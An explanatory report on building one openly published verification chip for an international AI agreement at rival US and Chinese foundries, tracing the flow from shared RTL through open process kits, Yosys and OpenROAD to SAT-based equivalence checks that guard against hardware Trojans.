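# Building one open verification chip at rival foundries and proving the results equivalent

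## From one shared design to two different chips

A verification chip is a small processor that sits beside an AI chip so that an outside party can check how the AI chip's owner uses it. It reads the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip and signs statements about them with a secret cryptographic key. Two rival states might use such chips to police an agreement on AI, but each would have reason to fear a chip made by the other. One way around this is to publish a single design, let each state manufacture it at home, and prove that both factories built what the design describes. Chip factories, or foundries, use different manufacturing processes, so two chips from one design differ in shape on almost every layer. Inspectors therefore cannot check for changes by laying one chip over the other.

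### What the chip would do under an agreement

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of the idea, in which a "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. The processors in a data centre could pool their records and sign a single statement, for instance that a model took fewer than an agreed number of arithmetic operations to train, without revealing the exact number or the model. The same hardware could support statements about a chip's approximate location or a model's score on an agreed test. A neutral inspector could in principle do this work, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust.

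The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. A channel for incidents needs no special hardware, but a cap on AI training could. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a cap, under a coalition led by the two countries, and relies on tracking AI chips and verifying their use because the parties do not trust one another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify compliance with rules on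 data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes needs narrow-purpose verification hardware inside the data centres.

### Why neither side accepts the other's chip

For any chip, the building state is the party whose foundry made it, and the inspecting state is the party that checks it. Each rival has both roles, since it builds its own chips and inspects the other's.

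The threat is that the state building the chip may control its own foundry and direct the engineers who prepare the design files, the staff who run the machines and the firm that tests the finished chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, assumes in its worst case that a government colludes with all its domestic companies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect well-resourced states to make the main attempts at cheating.

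The inspecting state fears a hardware Trojan, a deliberate, hidden change to a chip that alters what it does. A Trojan in a verification chip might make it undercount operations, or release the signing key to anyone who sent the right sequence of inputs. Factory tests would probably miss it, because they feed in ordinary inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, while a Trojan can stay inactive until a rare trigger. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) rates the assurance from such tests as negligible against sophisticated changes that leave normal behaviour intact.

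If the inspecting state supplied the chips, suspicion would shift to the inspected state, which would be letting its rival's electronics into its most sensitive data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the American policy institute RAND, warns that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

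Nuclear arms control ran into the same problem. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, says that decades of talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides could trust, although each felt safe enough with its own domestic chips. The draft *A system overview* concludes that the field should largely stop trying to make general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rivals can both trust. It says that three decades of treaty verification research failed at anything beyond extremely minimal custom chips.

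That record counts more heavily against a large processor than against a small one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a dedicated guarantee processor can be smaller and simpler than an AI accelerator, and that its makers could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. It would still be more than a minimal circuit, since the desired features include cryptography, authorised updates, a reliable clock, a random number generator and enough computing power to recheck about 1/192 of the work of one Nvidia Blackwell chip. Building at home makes the task easier, because each state starts with one chip it already trusts. The two sides' chips might also work in tandem, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests for blocs that cannot collaborate.

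### From source text to silicon

The two states would share a text that describes the chip at register-transfer level (the shared RTL). It lists the chip's registers, which are small memories that hold their values from one clock tick to the next, and the logic that computes their next values. It does not mention any factory's process. Engineers write it in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. For example, one line might set the register *allow* to 1 at each tick if *key valid* and *under limit* are both 1, and to 0 otherwise.

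To turn the text into a chip, a design team needs the foundry's process design kit (PDK), a set of files with the foundry's layout rules, models of its transistors and usually a library of standard cells. A standard cell is a ready-made small circuit, such as a NAND gate or a flip-flop (a one-bit register). Digital chips consist largely of long rows of these cells. Kits come from the foundry, as *InterPUF* (2026) notes, and here the foundry is the party under suspicion.

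The first translation is synthesis. A program reads the RTL, picks cells from the kit's library that together perform the same logic, and writes a netlist, which lists the cells in the design and the wires that join them. The netlist doesn't specify where anything goes, so a place-and-route program then gives each cell a position and each wire a path. It outputs the layout, a file of shapes on every layer of the chip, commonly in the GDSII format.

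The foundry uses the layout to make its masks, the plates that carry the patterns for the chip's layers. It shines light through a mask to print the pattern on a silicon wafer, then etches, dopes or coats the wafer accordingly before starting the next layer. Commercially, one company usually draws the layout and another makes the silicon. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) points out that the customer then depends on the foundry to follow the layout and the process steps exactly. Under a treaty, the inspecting state depends on its rival for everything from the kit to the finished wafer.

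### One gate at two foundries

The example line needs an AND of two signals. Chip libraries commonly build AND from a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, followed by an inverter that flips the result.

A standard NAND gate has four transistors. Two are connected in parallel between the power supply and the output, and either one pulls the output up to 1 when its input is 0. The other two are connected in series between the output and ground, and pull the output down to 0 only when both inputs are 1. This wiring diagram is the same at every foundry that offers the gate.

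The two foundries cannot use the same layout drawing. In the layout, a transistor forms wherever a narrow conducting strip crosses a patch of treated silicon. Suppose that foundry A makes its strips 60 nanometres wide and sets them 200 nanometres apart, centre to centre, while foundry B's process requires 50 and 210. (These figures are invented, but advanced processes often allow only a few fixed values.) To turn A's drawing into B's, an engineer would have to shrink the strips by a sixth and stretch the spacing by a twentieth, which can't be done by scaling the whole drawing. The foundries will also differ in the height of their cells, the position of the power lines and the width each transistor needs to switch fast enough. Some processes build transistors from upright fins, so a transistor's width can only be a whole number of fins.

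The two designs may differ even earlier, at synthesis. "Both inputs are 1" means the same as "neither input is 0", so a synthesis program using B's library might choose two inverters and a NOR gate, whose output is 1 only when both its inputs are 0. A's version then has six transistors and B's has eight. Both versions give the right output for all four input combinations.

An inspector who compared the two chips feature by feature would find differences throughout in the number, size and position of transistors. Nearly all would be harmless, so a Trojan would be hard to pick out among them.

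### Three claims for each chip

The inspecting state can instead compare each chip with that chip's design files and trace those files back to the source that both sides hold. This requires establishing three claims about each party's chip.

| Link | What the inspecting state wants to establish | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Netlist to shared RTL | The netlist gives the same outputs as the shared RTL for every permitted input sequence | Equivalence check: a mathematical proof that covers all those sequences |
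| Layout to netlist | The shapes in the layout form the circuit in the netlist | Layout-versus-schematic check (LVS): software extracts a circuit from the shapes and compares it with the netlist |
| Silicon to layout | The finished chip has the shapes in the layout file | Physical inspection: inspectors image the chip's layers and compare them with the file |

With the two parties labelled A and B, the whole argument fits on one line:

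chip A → layout A → netlist A → shared RTL ← netlist B ← layout B ← chip B

None of the six arrows runs directly from A's side to B's. If netlist A and netlist B each give the same outputs as the shared RTL for every permitted input sequence, they give the same outputs as each other, even if they look very different. This arrangement also isolates faults. For example, if layout A does not match netlist A, the fault is in A's half of the work, and the case for B's chip is unaffected.

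The checks represented by the arrows give different kinds of certainty. The equivalence check is a proof about behaviour. LVS matches one list of parts and connections against another. Physical inspection is a measurement, so it is subject to error, and it covers only the chips examined. The states can therefore prove things about files but can only gather evidence about chips. The proof also covers only outputs, and a chip with correct outputs might still leak its key through its timing or power use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists both among the leaks that a guarantee processor should prevent. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed countermeasures across design and manufacturing and found that no single technique protects well enough.

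The chain also assumes the shared RTL is sound. If someone had planted a weakness in it, both foundries would reproduce the weakness and all six checks would pass. This worry is plausible, and Aarne and Petrie recall the speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend an international review in which the designers justify every choice. They expect the chip's logic to be easier to verify after the fact than its physical defences against tampering.

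### The RAND-led proposals and the open problem

The RAND-led paper covers devices that states would attach to AI hardware, such as power sensors and taps on network cables. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same designs, keep them as simple as possible, publish them, vet them together and perhaps develop them jointly. The party under inspection would physically scan the devices for additions, take a random sample apart, oversee manufacture and assembly, and limit what the devices can transmit. The other party would rely on suppliers it trusts, its own vetting and enclosures that reveal tampering. Baker and colleagues call these precautions challenging and expect full scanning to be harder for the chips that analyse the data than for the devices that collect it.

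Chips made at two foundries can share a design only down to the RTL. Below that level, each party has its own netlist and layout, so the inspectors need a way to trace the silicon back to the shared RTL. Baker and colleagues' list of open research challenges includes checking whether a scanned hardware layout matches the source in a hardware description language. A customer who trusts the designer can leave that comparison to the designer, but here the designer, manufacturer and user may all be working together against the inspector. As of early 2025, Baker and colleagues found little or no work on most of the challenges they list, because the challenges assume such an unusual opponent.

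The paper divides the problem into parts. Inspectors would first confirm that the manufactured layout matches the claimed layout (the silicon-to-layout link), and then that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed netlist with no analog additions (the layout-to-netlist link). Analog additions are extra parts that work on continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. An equivalence check can cover the remaining step, from the netlist to the RTL.

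Baker and colleagues also mention a shortcut, rerunning the design programs on the published source to see whether the same netlist and layout come out. They see two obstacles: the programs may give different results from one run to the next, and a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A small verification chip should need far less computing, so the varying results are the harder problem. The inspecting state would also have to use the building state's process kit, because its own kit would produce a different chip.

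## Preparing the design and laying it out on each process

Before running any design tools, the two states have to settle which process each will build on and which parts of the chip the shared RTL describes completely. Most of a verification chip is ordinary digital logic, such as a processor core, a hash function and counters for arithmetic operations, which synthesis can rebuild from the cells in any foundry's design kit. A few blocks depend on the physics of particular transistors or on shapes that a foundry's engineers drew by hand, so each side has to remake those for its own process.

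### Blocks that each side must remake

Gürkaynak's *Five cases to show why open-source-hardware is Essential for modern SoC design* (2026) describes a clock generator that chip designers at ETH Zurich created in 2016 and have since adapted to at least five processes, from 65 down to 7 nanometres. Giving one version to another group takes six months on average, because the foundry, the supplier of the cells and the vendor of the design software may all have to agree. Open process kits would spare the two states most of that paperwork, but their engineers would still have to adapt the design to each process.

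For each such block, the states can agree on a wrapper, which is an RTL module with fixed inputs and outputs, and on a written specification of what the block inside must do. The rest of the design connects only to the wrapper, and each side puts its own version of the block inside. The equivalence check then covers the logic around the wrapper but not the block itself. Each of these blocks needs separate evidence, so the states should use few of them.

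The chip almost certainly needs on-chip memory. Static memory (SRAM) typically stores each bit in six transistors, packed so tightly that they need their own layout rules. Kits therefore tend to supply it as finished blocks in a few sizes. The largest in IHP's kit holds 2,048 words of 64 bits, while the largest in GlobalFoundries' kit holds 512 words of 8 bits. With these blocks, a wrapper for a 16-kibibyte memory would contain one IHP block, or 32 GlobalFoundries blocks plus the logic that selects among them.

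The specification for a memory would fix the number of words, how many ticks a read takes and which bits a write can change separately. It would also have to forbid cases that memory blocks handle differently, such as reading a word before writing it, or reading and writing the same word in one tick. Very small memories can use flip-flops instead of these blocks. A flip-flop needs about 20 transistors or more per bit, but it is a standard cell, so the equivalence check covers it.

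Input/output pads are the large cells at the chip's edge that connect it to the circuit board. They protect the transistors inside from static electricity and convert between the chip's internal voltage and the board's. A pad's wrapper needs only a signal for outgoing data, one for incoming data and one that switches the output on. The specification would add the pin voltage, the fastest signal the pad must carry, the pad's state during reset and a common pin arrangement so that either side's chip fits the same board.

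Fast links need analog transmitters and receivers. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) describes the difficulty of designing open versions of these as a main obstacle to opening up its chips further. The two states would do better to leave fast links out and use interfaces that ordinary pads can drive.

At the speeds that old processes reach, an oscillator on the circuit board can replace the chip's internal clock generator. Benini, Gürkaynak and Wallentowitz (2026), in *Democratizing Silicon*, call an internal generator essential for processes of 28 nanometres and below, where clocks run at 500 MHz to 2 GHz. For a slower chip, the clock specification needs only a frequency and a tolerance. However, anyone who can reach the clock wire can slow the clock, which would falsify any rate that the chip measures in ticks, or speed it up for an instant to make the processor skip a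 step. The oscillator should therefore be inside the tamper-proof enclosure.

A random-number source is easy to wrap but hard to verify. It usually turns electrical noise, or the irregular timing of a free-running oscillator, into bits. The wrapper can deliver one raw bit at a time, and the shared RTL can contain the logic that checks for stuck or biased bits and mixes the rest. But a foundry could replace the noise source with a generator whose starting value it knows, and the output would still pass every statistical test. To limit this attack, inspectors could feed in their own random bits when they install the chip, over a connection that the chip's owner cannot tap. The chip would hash both sets of bits together, and nobody could predict the result without knowing both. Some signature schemes, such as Ed25519, need no fresh randomness once the key exists, so the chip might not need the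 source again.

Fuses and other storage that survives a power cut vary most from kit to kit. GlobalFoundries' kit has a one-time programmable fuse, and one variant of SkyWater's process has flash memory, according to VLSIDA's *GlobalFoundries 180 nm MCU Open-Source PDK (gf180mcu)*. IHP's list of ready-made digital blocks includes neither. The states can avoid the problem by keeping the chip's software in an ordinary flash chip on the board and making the public key for checking the software's signature part of the shared RTL. The chip could generate its secret signing key at installation and hold it in SRAM powered by a battery inside the enclosure. Opening the enclosure could then cut the power and erase the key. A flat battery would also erase it, so the inspectors would have to come back.

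### Four open process kits

Foundries traditionally release their kits only under non-disclosure agreements, which would be awkward here because the inspecting state needs the building state's kit to check a layout. Edwards's *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* describes how the American foundry SkyWater broke with this practice in July 2020 by publishing its 130-nanometre kit with Google's backing. Other foundries have since published theirs. Publishing a kit also reveals less than the old practice suggests. Gürkaynak's *Are open source digital design flows ready for mainstream?* points out that a kit does not reveal how a foundry makes its chips, and that anyone who strips a chip layer by layer can measure much of what the kit contains.

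*Integrated Circuits design using open-source EDA tools and open-source PDK's* (Herman, 2025) compares four open kits on behalf of IHP, a German research institute that runs its own production line. It does not name the fourth kit, which it describes as a digital 55-nanometre process. This is almost certainly the kit that the Chinese foundry ICsprout released in October 2025, because the node, the missing cell shapes and the associated design software all match.

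| | SkyWater SKY130 | GlobalFoundries GF180MCU | IHP SG13G2 | ICsprout 55 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 130 nm | 180 nm, with larger high-voltage transistors | 130 nm, with added fast analog transistors | 55 nm |
| Standard cells | Several libraries | Two libraries of 229 cells each | 84 cells | 745 cells, without their internal shapes |
| Memory blocks | From a generator or third parties | Four sizes, 64 to 512 bytes | Six sizes, 512 bytes to 16 KiB | None at release |
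| Maturity | Proven in many open chips | Complete set of blocks, but experimental | Preview, not meant for production | Preview, mass production forbidden |
| Who controls the foundry | SkyWater, a US company with a factory in Minnesota | GlobalFoundries, a US-based company that makes these chips in Singapore | IHP, a German research institute | A company founded by the Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University |
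| Chips in 2026 | Yes, on shared runs | Yes, on shared runs | Yes, on IHP's shared runs | Yes, in small test batches |

On a shared run, several customers split the cost of one set of masks. Tiny Tapeout (2026), which combines many small designs on one chip, submitted a SKY130 chip to such a run in May 2026. The programme of FOSSi Foundation's *ORConf 2026* (2026), a conference on open chip design, lists talks on two completed GF180MCU runs and on working test chips from both processes. One of the test chips included GF180MCU memories and pads. IHP was also inviting designs for further runs, though its kit was still a preview.

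The number of copies matters for a treaty because inspectors will destroy some chips to examine them. The GF180MCU runs deliver 1,000 chips per design, with prices starting at $2,000. According to Herman's survey, IHP delivers 20 chips as standard, at €1,500 per square millimetre. States serious about an agreement would presumably pay for whole wafers of their own.

The foundry's location also matters. The United States could build on SKY130 at home, but CNX Software's *wafer.space lets you design your custom silicon just for $7 per die* (2025) reports that GlobalFoundries makes and packages the GF180MCU chips in Singapore. ICsprout's is the only one of the four kits with a Chinese foundry behind it. ICsprout says it developed the kit partly to have a complete path from design to chip that foreign policies on open-source manufacturing could not disrupt.

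ICsprout's kit is only partly open. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files, even commercially. But ECOS Team's *ICsprout 55nm Open Source PDK Officially Released!* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences group that helps to maintain the kit, says that the release covers only standard cells and pads, without their GDS files. Designers receive an outline of each cell that shows its size and pin positions, which is enough to place and wire a chip. An inspecting state would need the missing GDS files to check the layout down to its transistors, so any agreement would have to require their release.

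The first release also lacked memory blocks and an on-chip clock generator. ICsprout hopes to add both with outside help. In April 2026, Benini and colleagues still considered practical designs on this process "a bit far away". By August, 王 (2026) had reported in *ECOS Studio* that a processor, RetroSoC, was working at 100 MHz. The process is therefore usable at least for digital chips in small numbers. ICsprout's documentation rules out commercial mass production and, for the foreseeable future, restricts the kit to small test batches for teaching and research.

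A Chinese-American pair would probably be SKY130 and ICsprout's process. Their nominal feature sizes differ by more than a factor of two, and only one comes with full cell layouts.

### From RTL to netlist with Yosys

Both sides could use the same synthesis program, Yosys, which is free and open. It is the usual choice with the Western kits, and *ECOS Studio*, ECOS Team's design package for ICsprout's process, uses it too. The building state would run Yosys with its own kit and hand over the resulting netlist.

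Yosys first reads the RTL and works out which registers and operations it describes. It turns the *allow* line from the earlier example into a generic AND and flip-flop that belong to no foundry. Yosys then calls a second program, ABC, which simplifies the logic and maps it onto the kit's cells, as Sauter (2026) explains in a lecture on the open tools. ABC might build the AND from a NAND gate and an inverter, or drop the inverter if the next piece of logic needs the opposite of *allow*.

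The two netlists can differ much more in arithmetic. A plus sign in the RTL doesn't specify which kind of adder to build, and there are many. Some pass a carry from each digit to the next, which makes them small but slow. Others compute the carries in parallel, which is faster but takes more space. Benini and colleagues have written a library of arithmetic units with three versions of each, so that Yosys can trade size against speed. The design might need the fast adder on a slow process where the small one is enough on the rival process.

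Synthesis also deletes registers whose values never affect an output, merges those that always hold the same value, and may drop the designers' names for internal signals. These changes do not alter what the chip does, but they make the netlist harder to match with its source. The states could set the tools to preserve every register and its name, which would make the chip slightly larger.

The RTL of many modern designs is in SystemVerilog, which the open tools long struggled to read. *Basilisk* (2024) describes an open processor from ETH Zurich whose designers at first converted their source into Verilog, a simpler language. They later built a reader that takes SystemVerilog directly. Writing the verification chip in plain Verilog from the start would avoid a translation step and the disputes it could cause between the rivals who must both check the chip.

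A second input to synthesis is the constraints file, which sets the clock period and the timing of signals at the pins. To compare open and commercial tools fairly on IHP's process, *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) used the same RTL and constraints file for both and recorded the version of every tool and kit. The two states would need similar discipline. They could publish a common clock target that the slower process can meet, say 50 MHz, so that their chips run at the same clock rate.

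### From netlist to layout with OpenROAD

OpenROAD is the open place-and-route program that designers commonly pair with Yosys. ECOS Studio has its own equivalent, so the two sides might use different layout programs even if they share a synthesis program. Either layout program rewrites parts of the netlist as it runs.

The work starts with a floorplan. OpenROAD sets the chip's outline, places the memory blocks and pads, lays out rows for the standard cells and draws the grid of power wires. It also adds tap cells at regular intervals, which contain no logic and connect the silicon beneath the transistors to power or ground.

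The next step is placement. The program spreads the cells across the chip to keep the wires short, then shifts each one to a legal position in a row. It can then estimate the length of every wire, so it swaps some cells for stronger or weaker versions and inserts buffers, which are cells that repeat their input more strongly. If *allow* controls forty gates in distant parts of the chip, the program might add three buffers to carry the signal. It can also duplicate a gate so that each copy drives fewer others.

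In Yosys's netlist, a single clock wire runs to every flip-flop. No cell could drive so many inputs, and distant flip-flops would receive each tick late. OpenROAD replaces the wire with a clock tree, in which one buffer drives several others and each of those drives several more, until every flip-flop has a buffer nearby. A large chip may need thousands of these buffers. The program then looks for signals that travel so quickly that a new value could reach a flip-flop before it has stored the old one, and adds more buffers to delay them.

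Routing turns each connection into metal wire. OpenROAD first assigns every wire to a rough corridor, then draws its exact path through the layers. Long wires can collect electric charge during manufacture and damage the transistor gates they connect to. To prevent this, OpenROAD either breaks up the wire by moving part of it to another layer or adds a small diode cell to the netlist to drain the charge.

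The last step is to fill the empty space. Filler cells close the gaps in the rows to keep the power lines continuous, and some contain capacitors that steady the supply. Foundries also polish each layer flat, which works well only if metal covers the layer fairly evenly, so a fill program adds dummy metal shapes to the empty areas. These shapes aren't connected to anything, and they appear in the layout but not in the netlist.

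OpenROAD works with outlines of the cells, so the layout still lacks their internal shapes. Another program, KLayout in IHP's flow, merges in those shapes from the kit and writes the GDSII file. ICsprout first released its kit without the shapes, so only someone who had the unpublished shapes could complete this step.

By the end of place-and-route, the three cells that Yosys chose for *allow* may have become eight or nine. A Trojan could enter among the thousands of cells added at this stage, so the inspecting state should run its equivalence check on the netlist that comes out of place-and-route. The equivalence check ignores tap cells, fillers and diodes because they have no outputs, so only the comparison between layout and netlist can account for them.

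### What the open tools have built

The Basilisk chip is the best evidence of how much an open flow can handle. *Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes a 64-bit processor that was built on IHP's 130-nanometre process and runs Linux. The chip measures 34 square millimetres and contains the equivalent of 2.7 million NAND gates, of which standard cells account for 1.14 million. It runs at 62 MHz at its normal voltage and 102 MHz at a higher one. Its 24 SRAM blocks hold 114 kibibytes, used mainly as caches, and its main memory is on separate chips. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) reports that Basilisk was still the largest chip of its kind in November 2026.

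The open tools needed considerable tuning first. Improvements to synthesis raised the predicted clock speed from 33 to 77 MHz and cut cell area by more than a third, and adjustments to OpenROAD shrank the chip from 39 to 34 square millimetres. The result comes close to commercial quality. A signal in Basilisk passes through at most 51 gates in one clock cycle, compared with 46 in a chip that used the same design platform and commercial tools.

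Basilisk also lessens the concern raised in the RAND-led paper about the computing power needed to rerun the design programs. Sauter and colleagues report that synthesis took about two hours and place-and-route a day on an ordinary server processor. At that speed, an inspecting state could repeat the whole flow many times.

The flow was not fully open. Gürkaynak acknowledges that the team fell back on commercial software for the layout-rule check, LVS and one kind of simulation, and that Basilisk's pads are not the published ones. The first two are checks that rival states would most want to run with tools whose source code they can read. The processor also has features that a verification chip should drop, such as a debug port that gives full access to memory and would let anyone who plugged in a cable read the signing key.

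Speed is a harder limit. Rechecking the share of a Blackwell chip's work that *Technical Options* aims for would take roughly ten trillion operations a second. Basilisk at 62 MHz can do perhaps 0.12 billion. Its operations are 64-bit, while AI chips use shorter numbers, but even allowing for that, it is too slow by a factor of tens of thousands. Its fastest external connection carries 124 megabytes a second, a tiny fraction of an AI chip's traffic. A chip like this could check signatures, keep counts and sign statements about summaries it receives. Rechecking the AI chip's work or reading all its traffic would take a much newer process or a narrower design with many parallel units.

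Memory would be the main obstacle to moving Basilisk to ICsprout's process as first released. Storing its 114 kibibytes, or about 930,000 bits, in flip-flops the size of roughly six NAND gates each would take the area of 5.6 million gates, twice the size of the whole original chip. A 55-nanometre process fits several times as many gates per square millimetre as the original process, so the design might still fit, but it would waste power. ICsprout would need to supply SRAM, or the shared design would have to use only a few kibibytes of memory.

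Smaller chips have followed quickly. *Croc* (Zelioli, Sauter and colleagues, 2026) describes a course in which 65 students used the open flow to adapt a simple 32-bit processor. They finished 33 projects, 30 of which produced layouts fit for manufacture, and the university sent five to IHP. One of the five includes an accelerator for elliptic-curve cryptography, which many digital signatures use. MLEM, a demonstration chip from the same platform, runs at 82 MHz. A microcontroller of this class with a signing unit is much closer to what a verification chip needs than a computer that runs Linux is.

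Gürkaynak reports that in another project, 18 students redesigned a standard-cell library for IHP's process in one semester. Bertuletti (2025) lists a chip, Koopa, that uses new cells from the course and runs at 74 MHz. An inspecting state that distrusted its rival's cells could therefore design its own for the rival's process if it had the layout rules and transistor models. It would still have to trust the foundry's models or check them by measuring test chips.

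In April 2026, Benini and colleagues were preparing SeyrITA, an AI chip on a newer, 22-nanometre GlobalFoundries process. Tuning the open tools had raised its projected speed from 231 to 360 MHz and reduced its area by 42 percent. But the process kit is closed, so outsiders would need the foundry's permission to repeat the work. A European project that began in June 2026 aims to develop a complete open flow for 65 to 28 nanometres, according to FFG's *ODE4EC-DIG* (2026). The published accounts of Basilisk, MLEM, Koopa and SeyrITA describe manufacturing each chip at a single foundry.

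### One layout for several foundries

An older method would avoid separate layouts. From the 1980s MOSIS, an American service that arranged chip manufacture for universities and small customers, offered scalable layout rules called SCMOS. Designers drew every shape in whole multiples of a unit, λ (lambda), equal to about half the width of the narrowest transistor strip. MOSIS then set λ to a length that suited each foundry's process, so one layout could serve several foundries, and a design could move to a newer process by shrinking λ.

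If two rivals built from one such layout, their chips would have the same shapes at different scales, so inspectors could compare them feature by feature. The layout would take more space, because each shared rule has to satisfy whichever foundry is most demanding on that point. The invented foundries from the NAND example illustrate this if their figures are treated as minimums. Foundry A's strips are 60 nanometres wide, so its λ is 30 nanometres and its 200-nanometre spacing is 6.7λ. Foundry B's strips are 50 nanometres wide, so its λ is 25 nanometres and its 210-nanometre spacing is 8.4λ. The smallest whole-number spacing that satisfies both is 9λ.

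| | λ | Minimum spacing | Spacing at 9λ | Extra length | Extra area, if both directions grow alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry A | 30 nm | 200 nm | 270 nm | 35% | 82% |
| Foundry B | 25 nm | 210 nm | 225 nm | 7% | 15% |

Real processes have many rules, and the loss depends on how much those rules differ between processes. For a small verification chip on a cheap old process, even doubling the area might be tolerable. Longer wires would also make the chip somewhat slower.

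Other problems with a shared layout are harder to solve. It can use only the layers that every foundry offers. SKY130, for instance, has an extra wiring layer inside its cells that GF180MCU lacks, so a shared layout could not use it. Compact memories and pads follow special rules and would not scale with the rest of the design. Each foundry would also add its own metal fill and adjust the mask shapes to compensate for optical blurring, so chips made from the same layout would still differ in detail. The method fails on advanced processes that permit only a few fixed widths and spacings.

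MOSIS no longer supports these rules. Edwards notes that the rules worked across foundries because they were too conservative to reveal any one foundry's limits, and that MOSIS still kept the transistor models confidential. To revive the method, two states would have to write new rules for their own pair of processes and test them in silicon.

A more recent approach shares the instructions for drawing a layout and lets the shapes vary by process. F-Si wiki's *PDKMaster & co* (2022) introduces PDKMaster, a software framework that takes a description of a process and generates standard cells, pads and SRAM to fit its rules. According to the project files at FOSS EDA Tools, its developers used SKY130 for a test chip with a portable memory generator. Memories and pads are the blocks that synthesis cannot carry from one process to another, so such a generator would help produce them for each process.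 The two states could agree on its source code as they do on the RTL, and only the process descriptions would differ.

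## Proving that a netlist matches the shared source

After place-and-route, the inspecting state has the shared RTL, which it helped write, and a netlist of perhaps tens of thousands of cells produced by its rival's software. It must then prove that the two behave the same way.

An equivalence check reasons about the logic of the netlist and the shared source, because simulating both on every possible input is impractical. A block that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits, so it has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Testing a sample would not be enough, because if a Trojan reacts to just one of those inputs, a trillion random tests have about one chance in 18 million of hitting it. Most blocks also contain registers, so their outputs depend on earlier inputs too.

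### Splitting the problem at the registers

The checker first pairs registers in the shared RTL with flip-flops in the netlist. If the RTL has a 16-bit register called *count*, the netlist should contain 16 flip-flops that hold the same bits, usually under recognisable names. Synthesis rewrites the logic between registers, but with ordinary settings it leaves most registers where they were.

The pairs divide both descriptions into pieces of logic. Each piece computes the next value of one register, or the value of one output pin, from the current register values and input pins. A piece has no memory, so its output depends only on its present inputs. A netlist with 5,000 flip-flops becomes 5,000 fairly small problems, plus one for each output pin.

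The checker then joins each piece of the source to its partner from the netlist in a circuit called a miter. Both pieces receive the same inputs, and an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, compares their outputs. If the pieces have several outputs, each pair of outputs gets its own XOR gate, and an OR gate combines the results (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*). The two pieces are equivalent if no input can make the miter output 1.

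To find out, the checker uses a SAT solver, a program that takes a list of logical conditions and either finds values that meet them all or proves that no such values exist. The conditions here describe every gate in the miter and require its output to be 1. As Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EquivFusion*, an answer of "SAT" comes with an input on which the pieces disagree, and "UNSAT" means they agree on every input.

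### One line of source and two netlists

Suppose that the shared RTL contains a one-bit register q, two inputs a and b, and this rule:

next q = (a AND b) XOR q

At each tick, q flips if a and b are both 1, and otherwise keeps its value. Kit A has AND and XOR cells, so netlist A copies the source directly. With kit B, synthesis picks a NAND cell and an XNOR cell, whose output is 1 when its two inputs are equal. The NAND inverts the first result and the XNOR inverts the second, so the inversions cancel. Suppose a faulty version of netlist B has a NOR cell instead of the NAND.

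| a | b | q | Next q in the source and netlist A | NAND output | Next q in netlist B | NOR output | Next q in faulty B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
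| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Netlist B agrees with the source in all eight cases. The faulty netlist fails in the four cases where a differs from b, and the solver would return one of them, such as a = 0, b = 1, q = 0. The faulty netlist would have passed a test that always set a and b to the same value.

A solver can prove that the two netlists match without filling in the whole table. If a AND b is 1, the NAND output is 0, and both netlists flip q. If a AND b is 0, the NAND output is 1, and both leave q unchanged. The solver needs only these two cases and never has to pick a value for q. On a block with 64 inputs, shortcuts like this replace the 585 years of testing.

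The solver works with conditions called clauses. For instance, an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes three clauses: "a or not c", "b or not c", and "not a or not b or c". Slides from ISPD, a conference on chip layout, describe a half adder, the circuit that adds two bits, in seven clauses. According to the slides, solvers very quickly handle problems with ten thousand to a million clauses, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every circuit.

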